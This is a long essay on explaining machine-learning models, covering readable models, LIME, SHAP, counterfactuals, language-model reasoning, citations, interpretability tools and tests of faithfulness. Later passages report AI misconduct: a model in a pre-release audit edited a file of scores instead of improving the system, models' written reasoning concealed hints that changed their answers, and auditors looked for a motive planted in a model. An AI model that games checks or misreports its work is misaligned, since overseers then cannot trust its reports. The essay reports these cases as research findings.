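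The rankings don't measure how much readable models help analysts improve the data, which Rudin claims is one of the main benefits of such models. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results let the team correct the records and abandon false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more. TabArena uses each table largely as it stands, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that reworking the inputs could change the ranking. But a team could use a readable model to clean its data and then train an opaque one on the result, so this benefit isn't necessarily a reason to use the readable model for the final decision.

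The accuracy lost by using a simpler model also varies greatly between tasks, as Koike found with six datasets. On a set of diabetes records, an additive model with one curve per input had an AUC of 0.829, and adding pairs of inputs raised it only to 0.831. On bicycle rentals, adding pairs cut the typical error from about 100 to 49. The effect of the hour probably depends on the day, since commuters cycle at eight on a Monday but not on a Sunday, and separate curves for hour and day cannot represent that. Koike's own model, which uses 15 smooth maps that are easier to read, had an error of 66 on the rentals and an AUC of 0.824 on the diabetes records.

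Analysts also can't easily predict which readable model will work best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and short formulas found by computer search usually did best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at yes/no predictions, and the characteristics of a dataset gave little guidance about which to choose. Methods that searched for especially compact models took much longer to train. The study included no opaque models, so it does not measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable one.

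A buyer can therefore learn little about a particular task from averages. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same problem. This would help a hospital or bank decide whether any gain in accuracy is worth the loss of readability. Rudin also suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. That rule would have less effect now than in 2018, because readable models match the accuracy of the newest opaque models less often.

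### Text, images and open-ended analysis

The case for readable models is much weaker when the data has no meaningful columns. Rudin accepts that the choice of method matters more for images and sound, but argues that designers can still make image models partly readable. One approach compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training images and shows the user the matches, such as a sparrow's head or throat. These models were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey that Rudin co-wrote, claims that readable models have matched the accuracy of opaque ones even on the hardest image benchmarks. The gaps of three to seven points in the 2026 concept models suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for models whose explanations are limited to a few named concepts.

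Text presents a similar problem. A score sheet can take "no matching purchase order" from a database, but an interview has to be read before the sheet can score it. If a language model reads it, the final calculation is readable but the step before it is opaque.

This arrangement can still be useful. In the study of two hundred staff interviews, a language model could mark each interview for items such as "criticises a manager" or "mentions night shifts", and quote the passage it relied on. A short rule could then count the interviews that contain both. The analyst could check any mark against its passage, which is easier than checking a finished theme. But the analyst would have to choose the items in advance, and people often conduct interviews to learn things they had not thought to ask about.

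Models simple enough to read usually can't write a research report or summarize a long document. For example, no score sheet or set of curves can write a forecast for a new bus route from planning documents.

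## The view that reasons can be recovered from an opaque model

A transport department that uses an opaque model to forecast bus ridership can still try to find out why the model predicted 9,000 passengers a day. Researchers have developed several kinds of methods for recovering these reasons, so the department does not have to give up the stronger model to get an explanation.

### Why explain a model instead of replacing it

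Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complex even for experts to interpret. They write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", but for a complex model they propose using a simpler approximation as the explanation. The user can then choose a complex model for its accuracy and still have a clear explanation.

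Rudin objects that a simple imitation of an opaque model has to be wrong somewhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, accept this and set the more modest aim of local fidelity, which requires an explanation to match the model only for cases close to the one in question. Similarly, a flat map of one town can be accurate enough to walk by, even though a flat map of the whole Earth is distorted.

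Explanations can also expose faults that accuracy tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from an online discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. But an explanation of one of its answers listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the important words, though they have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The test messages had the same pattern, so the test could not reveal the problem. Anyone who read the explanation could see that the classifier would do badly on other writing about religion.

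The same methods work on almost any model, which helps buyers. A hospital comparing three vendors' systems can use one method to explain each system's result for the same patient, and can keep using that method when it changes systems.

### Local surrogates

The method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced is called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It builds a small model, or surrogate, that imitates the opaque one around a single case:

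1. Describe the case as a list of items that a person can recognise, such as the words in a message or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some items removed at random. In a photograph, a removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, with higher weights for copies that are closer to the original.
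5. Fit a weighted sum of a few items to the recorded outputs. The size of each item's weight shows how much it matters.

The last step chooses the simple model g that minimises

sum over all copies of: closeness × (opaque model's output − g's output)²

while using no more than a set number of items, such as ten.

For example, suppose the auditor wants to know why an invoice scored 0.82, and considers only two items. An engineer runs the system on every combination:

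| Bank details changed | Purchase order missing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.82 |
| No | Yes | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | 0.74 |
| No | No | 0.34 |

If all four rows count equally, the best-fitting sum is 0.335, plus 0.41 if the bank details changed and 0.07 if the purchase order is missing. This sum is within 0.005 of every score in the table. The auditor learns that, for this invoice, the bank details matter about six times as much as the purchase order.

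A real case has more items, so LIME samples the combinations instead of trying them all. In 2016, LIME used 5,000 altered copies to explain one answer from a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one answer from a large image network took about ten minutes.

The list of items limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their brown tint. The tint covers the whole picture, so removing patches will not identify it as the reason. A weighted sum also fits poorly if small changes to the case make the output change erratically. LIME can measure this fit, and the auditor should ask for that figure along with the explanation.

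The user also has to decide how quickly a copy's weight should fall as it becomes less like the original, and there is no obviously correct rate. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's settings were rules of thumb. As a result, the weights LIME gives to the inputs may not add up to the model's output, and an input's weight can fall even when the model comes to rely on that input more.

### Shapley attributions

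To avoid these problems, Lundberg and Lee used a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Their method, SHAP, treats a model's inputs as the members and its output as the earnings. If the inputs are added one at a time, each changes the output by an amount that depends on which inputs were added before it. SHAP averages this amount over every possible order, and the average is the input's Shapley value.

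For a model with n inputs, the share that goes to input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the model's output when it is given only those inputs. The sum covers every such S, including the empty set. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

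Suppose a model estimates the percentage chance that a pump will fail within a week, using its vibration (A) and its temperature (B). With no inputs known, the output is 10. With A alone it is 30, with B alone it is 20, and with both it is 60. There are two possible orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

- A adds 30 − 10 = 20 if it comes first and 60 − 20 = 40 if it comes second. Its share is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30.
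- B adds 20 − 10 = 10 if it comes first and 60 − 30 = 30 if it comes second. Its share is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20.

The shares add up to 50, the full rise from 10 to 60. The maintenance team can report that vibration accounts for 30 points of the rise and temperature for 20.

But a different model can produce the same report:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no inputs known | 10 | 10 |
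| Output with A alone | 30 | 40 |
| Output with B alone | 20 | 30 |
| Output with both | 60 | 60 |
| A's share | 30 | 30 |
| B's share | 20 | 20 |

In the second model, A always adds 30 and B always adds 20, whichever comes first. In the first model the inputs interact, because each adds 20 points more when the other is already known. The shares don't show this difference, which could matter to the team. If the temperature sensor turns out to be broken and the team has to ignore its reading, the second model's estimate falls from 60 to 40, as B's share of 20 suggests, but the first model's falls to 30.

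Some versions of SHAP report interactions between pairs of inputs separately. This recovers what the simple shares lose in the pump example, but a model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, which is too many for most people to read.

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values mainly with a proof. They consider explanations that start from a baseline and add one number per input, and they require three properties. The numbers must add up to the model's output. An input that is missing from the case must get zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs, its number must not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties. This is a strong reason to prefer them to other attributions of the same form, but it does not show that one number per input is enough to explain the output.

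SHAP also depends on how it treats unknown inputs, because most models cannot run with an input missing. To estimate the output when only vibration is known, an engineer can combine this pump's vibration with the temperatures of many other pumps, run the model on each combination and average the results. This shortcut treats the inputs as independent, so it may pair the vibration of a pump at full speed with the temperature of one that is switched off. The model's output for such a combination may mean very little.

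An input's share also depends on the comparison group. In a model that is a weighted sum of independent inputs, the share is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the group's average. If each degree adds two points and a pump is at 70°C, temperature gets 20 points when the pump is compared with all pumps, which average 60°C. It gets 4 points when the pump is compared only with older pumps, which average 68°C. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives one should name the group.

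The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of inputs, since 20 inputs already form more than a million sets. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values from a sample of sets. One of their methods fits a weighted sum to altered copies, as LIME does, but uses Shapley's rule to decide how much each copy counts instead of setting this by hand.

### Counterfactuals

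Someone refused a loan may have little use for a list of how much each input contributed to the decision. A counterfactual explanation instead identifies the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the output. In Karimi's scheme, LIME and SHAP help answer how a model turns inputs into outputs, while counterfactuals address why it made one decision rather than another.

To find one, a program searches for an altered case x′ that minimises

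distance between x and x′, provided the model gives the desired answer for x′

where x is the original case. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant who earns $42,000 a year and owes $15,000. The program tries nearby combinations and finds that the model would approve the loan if the applicant owed $10,000, or if the applicant earned $48,000.

Which change is smaller depends on how the program compares debt with income. A common approach divides each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants. If debts typically vary by $10,000 and incomes by $20,000, the change in debt counts as 0.5 and the change in income as 0.3, so the program would recommend a higher income. But the applicant may have enough savings to pay off $5,000 of debt and no prospect of a raise. Offering several counterfactuals would partly answer Rudin's complaint that the lender cannot know which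 change is easiest.

Counterfactuals are especially useful for telling people what an output means for them. The applicant learns how far the application was from approval and what might change the result, without having to understand the model and without the lender having to publish it. Counterfactuals can also be informative when the applicant can't act on them. If the only small change that leads to approval is a different postcode or a younger age, the applicant may have grounds for a complaint.

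The advice can still fail, because changing one thing often changes another. An applicant who switches jobs to earn $48,000 will have spent zero months with their new employer, and the model may count that against them. Karimi has argued that useful advice requires a causal model of how the applicant's circumstances affect one another. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time the applicant returns.

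Analysts can use the same idea to test a finding. At the border post, they needed to know whether the AI system's warning was independent of the informant's report. If they can rerun the system without that report and it still warns of an attack, the warning has some other support. If the warning disappears, they should not count it as a second piece of evidence.

### Written reasoning and self-explanations

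LIME and SHAP are harder to use on a long report from a language model, because there is no single score to explain and thousands of words could have influenced the report. But the model can also write its own explanation in ordinary language.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation produced afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer, because each new word depends on the words before it. In the bus forecast, the reasoning might show that the model found no figures for evening travel and assumed it was half of daytime travel, even if the finished report left this out. The planner could then replace the assumption with a local count.

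A model's written reasoning is most useful as a source of leads. An assumption that appears in it is worth checking, but the absence of an assumption proves little, because a model can work out steps without writing them down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside the model. Most users of the main commercial models can read only a summary of this reasoning.

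A self-explanation is easier to get, since the user only has to ask the model why it gave its answer. The model then generates new text based on the conversation so far. That text may be a good argument for the answer even if it does not describe how the model reached it. For example, if an analyst asks why a model found "distrust of management" in the staff interviews, the model may cite complaints about cancelled meetings. The analyst can look up those complaints and judge whether they support the theme. An appeal court uses a judge's written reasons in a similar way.

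Some evidence suggests that models can report part of their internal activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told the company's model, Claude, to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, they found an internal pattern for "soccer". When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby, so the report depended on the internal pattern. But naming a sport is much simpler than explaining a forecast, and only further tests can show how often longer accounts are faithful.

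### Citations that link claims to sources

Research tools based on language models often attach a source to each claim. A reader who opens the source can check the claim without knowing how the model produced it. For many analysts, attaching sources is the most practical of these methods, because the US sourcing rules already require people to do the same.

However, a citation does not record the model's reasoning, because the model may have written the claim from patterns in its training data and found a source afterwards. The source also has to exist, contain the relevant passage, and support the claim as strongly as the report states it. If the bus forecast cites a real study for the claim that night services raise passenger numbers by 20%, but the study covers one city that had just made its buses free, the claim is stronger than the study supports.

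Models can also produce convincing but wrong citations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about a less well-known researcher, the model responded that it could not confidently name one. The team traced the difference to internal features linked to familiar names, which suppress other features that lead the model to decline. Karpathy's name activated the familiar-name features even though the model did not have a correct answer. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model also declined the question about Karpathy.

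Two audits from 2025 measured how often sources support the claims that cite them. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues asked seven language models 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement.

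*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, examined AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which search many sources and write long reports. Depending on the system, 40% to 80% of citations supported the statements they were attached to. The deep research tools were less overconfident than the AI search engines and could cite sources for most of their statements, but many were still unsupported.

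Both teams used language models to judge whether a source supported a claim, and compared a sample of these judgements with human ones. An unsupported claim may still be true. The tools have changed since these audits, so the exact rates may not apply to current versions, but the findings give analysts good reason to open the sources.

Support rates are also lower for whole responses than for single statements. If each statement independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a response with ten statements is fully supported only about 35% of the time. In a long report, some citations will fail at almost any realistic error rate.

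If a planner checks ten random citations from a long report and all ten hold up, the planner can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of the report's citations are bad. It makes more sense to start by checking the claims that the conclusion depends on. In the bus forecast, these might be the local population, the share of people who commute and the effect of the fare.

### Features and paths inside a language model

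Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover reasons from a model's computation. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to a single idea, because the model represents more ideas than there are numbers in a list and has to spread each idea across many numbers.

To separate the ideas, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, as De Santis and colleagues did to find concepts for their image classifiers. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe its three parts:

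h = ReLU(W₁x + b)

x′ = W₂h

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + α × (sum of the entries in h)

The list x contains the model's activations. The first line turns it into a much longer list, h, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. The second line uses h to reconstruct x as closely as possible. Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, W₂ and b to reduce the loss, which rises when the reconstruction is poor and when the entries in h are large. α controls the balance between the two. The network therefore learns to represent each list of activations with only a few non-zero entries in h.

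Each entry in h is a feature. To find out what it represents, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. They often use another language model to generate a label, such as "references to London". The label is an interpretation and may be too broad, too narrow or wrong.

Features show what the model represents, but not how one feature leads to another. Lindsey and colleagues traced these links in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method from their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They built a replacement model that imitates parts of the original with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others, removed the minor features and grouped those with similar meanings. The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it by suppressing groups of features in the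 original model and watching how its answer changed.

One of their examples is a medical question. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is high, and her liver tests are slightly abnormal. The model has to name the one other symptom the doctor should ask about, and it answers "visual disturbances".

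This is a sensible answer, because the case suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight. The word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt, but the researchers found features for it inside the model. Features for pregnancy activated them most strongly, followed by features for blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for its other symptoms, including disturbed vision and protein in the urine. The model also had weaker activity for an alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

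If this account is right, suppressing the preeclampsia features should change the answer, and it did. The model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative diagnosis. A doctor could use such an account to see which diagnosis led to the question and which of the patient's symptoms counted most.

### How far these methods reach

The example is a textbook case with one obvious diagnosis, and Lindsey and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. In another case, a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph did not show whether the model was comparing the likely diagnoses or using a looser association. The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model did. A trained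 person could usually understand a graph within an hour or two, not counting further tests.

Two methods from 2026 produce output that is easier to read. Anthropic's Jacobian lens finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment. When Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

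An analyst can also use the lens to find something that isn't visible in a finished result. In a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file of scores instead. The pattern for "manipulation" became active as the model typed the false figures. Someone who received only the new scores might have reported the improvement as real.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main results on an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting what to investigate, because it will miss some important things and raise false alarms. The lens can identify only ideas that correspond to a single word or part of a word, which excludes many that an analyst would care about.

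The other method, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), produces whole sentences. Researchers train one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activations from that description. Better descriptions should allow better reconstructions. In one test, AI auditors looked for a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. They found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with this method, compared with less than 3% using other tools. But the descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model was processing. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them in other ways.

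All these methods require access to a model's internal activity. Anthropic can study Claude this way, but its customers cannot. An organisation that wants to do this work itself needs a model whose parameters it can download.

### An application in finance

Banks have started to explore these methods because regulators expect them to understand the models they use. *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), published in September by the trade publication Risk.net, presents mechanistic interpretability as a way to identify and locate changes in a model's computation. Tatsat and Shater both work on quantitative analysis at Barclays. A Risk.net podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), introduces the work as a method for monitoring AI. An earlier paper, *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024), discussed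 uses in financial services.

Tatsat and Shater's 2025 preprint of the same title reports experiments with small open models. In one, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to find a feature related to credit risk in Google's Gemma-2B model. They then asked the model to rate financial statements on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, first normally and then with that feature strengthened. People had already labelled the statements by what they implied about a company's ability to pay its debts.

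Strengthening the feature raised the number of "very positive" statements that the model labelled correctly from 654 to 953, and reduced the number of neutral statements it mistook for "somewhat positive" from 132 to 36. This suggests that the feature affects how the model judges credit news, and that a bank might adjust a model without retraining it. To show that the feature's meaning caused the improvement, researchers would also need to strengthen unrelated features and find no similar improvement.

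Another experiment looked for biased language in loan files. Tatsat and Shater identified features that became active on biased sentences, and calculated what share of all the active features they made up:

| Sentence in the loan file | Share of bias-related features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is a single mother with irregular income, so the loan is high-risk | 41% | Flagged |
| Women who run businesses often default, so the loan is denied | 36% | Flagged |
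| The applicant has a stable job and a good credit score | 28% | Not flagged |
| The assessment used income and the ratio of debt to income | 25% | Not flagged |

The sentences, paraphrased here, are among five that the researchers wrote for the experiment, so the results give no error rate for real files. Even the most neutral sentence reached 25%, so the percentage cannot be read as the probability of bias. A flagged sentence resembles biased language, but the bank may still have treated the applicant fairly. A bank could also discriminate without using such language.

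The same problem affects a proposed check for false statements. The system measures how much of the model's activity comes from two finance-related features, and looks up official documents if the share is below 20%. This can detect that an answer has little financial content. But a confident, false statement about a filing deadline might activate those features as strongly as a true one, and the system would then not look up the documents.

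Tatsat and Shater say that financial firms have not yet widely adopted these techniques, and that tracing a large model's computation by hand is not feasible. For now, a bank's analysts are more likely to use attributions, counterfactuals and citations, which require less access and less specialist knowledge. The methods also suit different people:

| Method | Access needed | Question it answers | Who can use the answer |
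|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Permission to run the model many times | How: which inputs mattered most for cases close to this one | Developers and auditors |
| SHAP | The same, plus data on a comparison group | How: how far each input moved the output from the group's average | Developers and auditors |
| Counterfactual | Permission to run the model many times, plus knowledge of what the person can change | What it means: what would have led to a different result | Applicants and others affected by a decision |
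| Written reasoning | The provider's permission to read it | How, in part: which steps and assumptions the model wrote down | Analysts looking for points to check |
| Self-explanation | The ability to ask the model a further question | What it means: what argument could support the answer | Readers who can check the argument against the evidence |
| Citations | The cited sources | What it means: what evidence there is for a claim | Analysts and anyone who relies on their reports |
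| Mechanistic interpretability | The model's parameters and internal activity | How: which internal features led to the output | Specialist researchers and the model's developers |

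## Whether the recovered reasons are the real ones

An explanation that attributes a score of 0.82 to a supplier's new bank details helps the auditor only if those details actually affected the score. The auditor can't compare the explanation with the model's true reasons, because those are what the explanation is meant to reveal. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly.

### Testing an explanation without knowing the answer

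One way to test an explanation is to change the input it names. An engineer restores the old bank details, runs the model again and sees whether the score falls. Another test is to replace the model's trained parameters with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on anything the model learned.

Researchers can also plant a cause and see whether the explanation reveals it. For instance, they could stamp a red dot on every fraudulent invoice in the training data, so that the model learns to rely on red dots. Another test is whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. A reader who learns that bank details matter should get better at guessing how the model will score the next invoice.

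*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that even common tests of the same general type can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The sufficiency test keeps only the inputs that an explanation names, and the explanation does well if the model's score barely changes. The comprehensiveness test removes those inputs instead, and the explanation does well if the score falls a long way.

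Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a refusal score of 90. The applicant has a lot of debt, missed a payment and started a new job. The lender wants to know whether the missed payment or the new job better explains the score.

| Information the model receives | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| Missed payment, new job and high debt | 90 |
| Missed payment only | 70 |
| New job only | 30 |
| New job and high debt | 85 |
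| Missed payment and high debt | 72 |

The score falls by 20 when the model is given only the missed payment, and by 60 when it is given only the new job, so the missed payment does better on sufficiency. But removing the missed payment lowers the score by only 5, while removing the new job lowers it by 18, so the new job does better on comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. The missed payment produces a high score by itself, but the new job and the debt together also produce a high score without it.

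Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who chooses a test has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. They examine a procedure that a US bank proposed for selecting the reasons in credit-refusal notices, and find that the purpose of the notices supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open. An applicant who wants to know what to fix probably has more use for comprehensiveness, which shows what happens when one thing changes and the rest stay the same.

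### Heat maps that ignored the model

Many early explanations of image classifiers were heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) scrambled the classifiers one layer at a time and redrew the maps. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change. Those from plain gradients and GradCAM did, so these two methods passed the test.

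The team also shuffled the labels in the training data, so a picture of a shoe might be labelled "coat". The classifiers memorised more than 95% of these labels but could only guess on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. A doctor seeing such a map of a scan might recognise the outline of an organ and conclude that the classifier had looked in the right place.

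*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the scrambling test depends on the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. A method that fails on one kind of picture may therefore work on another. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, since it shows only that the map depends on the model.

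A heat map can also miss the cause of an error when that cause is not in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a red square to the training photographs of sheep. The model learned to rely on the square, and often labelled sheep without one as cows. A heat map of a mislabelled sheep could not highlight the missing square. The researchers found the problem by tracing the error back to the training photographs that had influenced it most.

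### Attributions that disagree

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same output, and the results often conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often encountered such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

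The team then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. On criminal records with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, where both scored whole patches instead of single pixels. When the researchers asked practitioners how they would settle such conflicts, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

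Some disagreement between explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP is harmless, because they measure different things. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a warning not to trust a single explanation without further checks. It adds that methods can agree and all be wrong, so a majority vote among three of them does not test faithfulness.

### What a SHAP value does not reveal

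Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the output and the group average. It is linear if an input that does not interact with others gets the same share it would get in a model containing only that input.

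The problem appears even with one input. Suppose two models predict pump failures from temperature alone. Both give a pump at 70°C a 30% chance of failing, and both average 10% across all pumps, so SHAP attributes 20 percentage points to temperature in each. But at 75°C, the first model would predict a 40% chance and the second 20%. The SHAP value is correct for both models, but it does not show whether a hotter pump would get a higher or lower estimate. Similarly, a SHAP value of zero does not show that the model ignores an input.

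The theorem extends this to large models. Suppose an auditor uses SHAP values to decide whether a classifier responds to a watermark on X-rays. If the auditor's rule has at least an 80% chance of flagging any classifier that responds to the watermark, it cannot guarantee more than a 20% chance of clearing one that doesn't. The auditor could get the same guarantees by flagging 80% of classifiers at random.

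This result is about what can be guaranteed when the model could be almost any member of a flexible family, such as neural networks. It does not prove that SHAP misleads people about a particular model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tables and three sets of images, with ten neural networks for each. They used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

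They propose asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it, which is slow but requires no attribution. About 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly.

### Newer tests of attributions

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, built artificial data from which they could cleanly remove one part, such as the wings from a picture of a bird. They treated the resulting change in the model's output as that part's true importance and compared it with the importance that nine attribution methods assigned to it, with a similarity of 1 being a perfect match. KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that fits a weighted sum to altered copies of the input.

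| Data | Best method | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white images | 0.38 (two methods tied) | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Time series | 0.52 (RISE) | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Tables with three inputs | 0.98 (plain gradients) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

No method did well on all three kinds of data, so a method's record on tables is a poor guide to how it will do on images. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, though, because when inputs interact, SHAP would not match a removal test even if it worked perfectly. In the earlier pump example, removing the vibration reading lowers the output by 40 points and removing the temperature lowers it by 30, but their SHAP shares are 30 and 20. The team also ran KernelSHAP with only 25 samples on the images and tables, which may have made its estimates rough.

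Other results are more favourable. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored explanations on a scale where random attributions score about 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On California house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. On wine quality, where the inputs are 11 correlated chemical measurements, they scored 0.29 and 0.31. Attributions for tabular data like this contain real information about the model, though the wine scores are too low to justify relying on the exact ranking.

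SHAP can also be better at detecting what is present than what is missing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP could identify which internal features of a language model were affected by a known edit, using 100 pairs of texts that differed only by that edit. SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52 when it removed something, where 0.5 is chance. The red square on the sheep photographs caused a similar difficulty, because an absence can drive an output without leaving anything to highlight.

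### Explanations that change when the model is retrained

An attribution can be faithful to one model and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Suppose a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely correlated. A model can rely mostly on either one and be equally accurate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every input above or below every other.

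The proof uses two equally good models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so it can't be stable, because a stable ranking is the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to call the inputs tied, but then the ranking is not complete.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They recommend training at least 25 models and averaging the attributions, which reduces reversals to below 1% but leaves ties between inputs that the data cannot separate. For a researcher who wants to know whether income or the ratio matters more in general, a tie accurately reflects what the data can show. It is less relevant to a refused applicant, whose decision came from one model. That model's attribution may describe the decision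 correctly, even though retraining could have produced a different reason.

Choosing a different kind of model has a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that gave the same predictions. The SHAP rankings differed substantially in 35.4% of the comparisons. They usually agreed between two tree-based models, but often differed between a tree-based model and a linear one. One defendant's high-risk label came mainly from previous convictions in one model and from age in another. Two systems that agree on every case may therefore give a court different reasons.

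### Hints that written reasoning leaves out

With language models, researchers can plant a cause in the question itself. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues biased multiple-choice questions, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct answer was always (A). The biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The models' written explanations for their wrong answers almost never mentioned the bias.

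Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. Researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting an answer. When the model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In the other cases, someone who read the full reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

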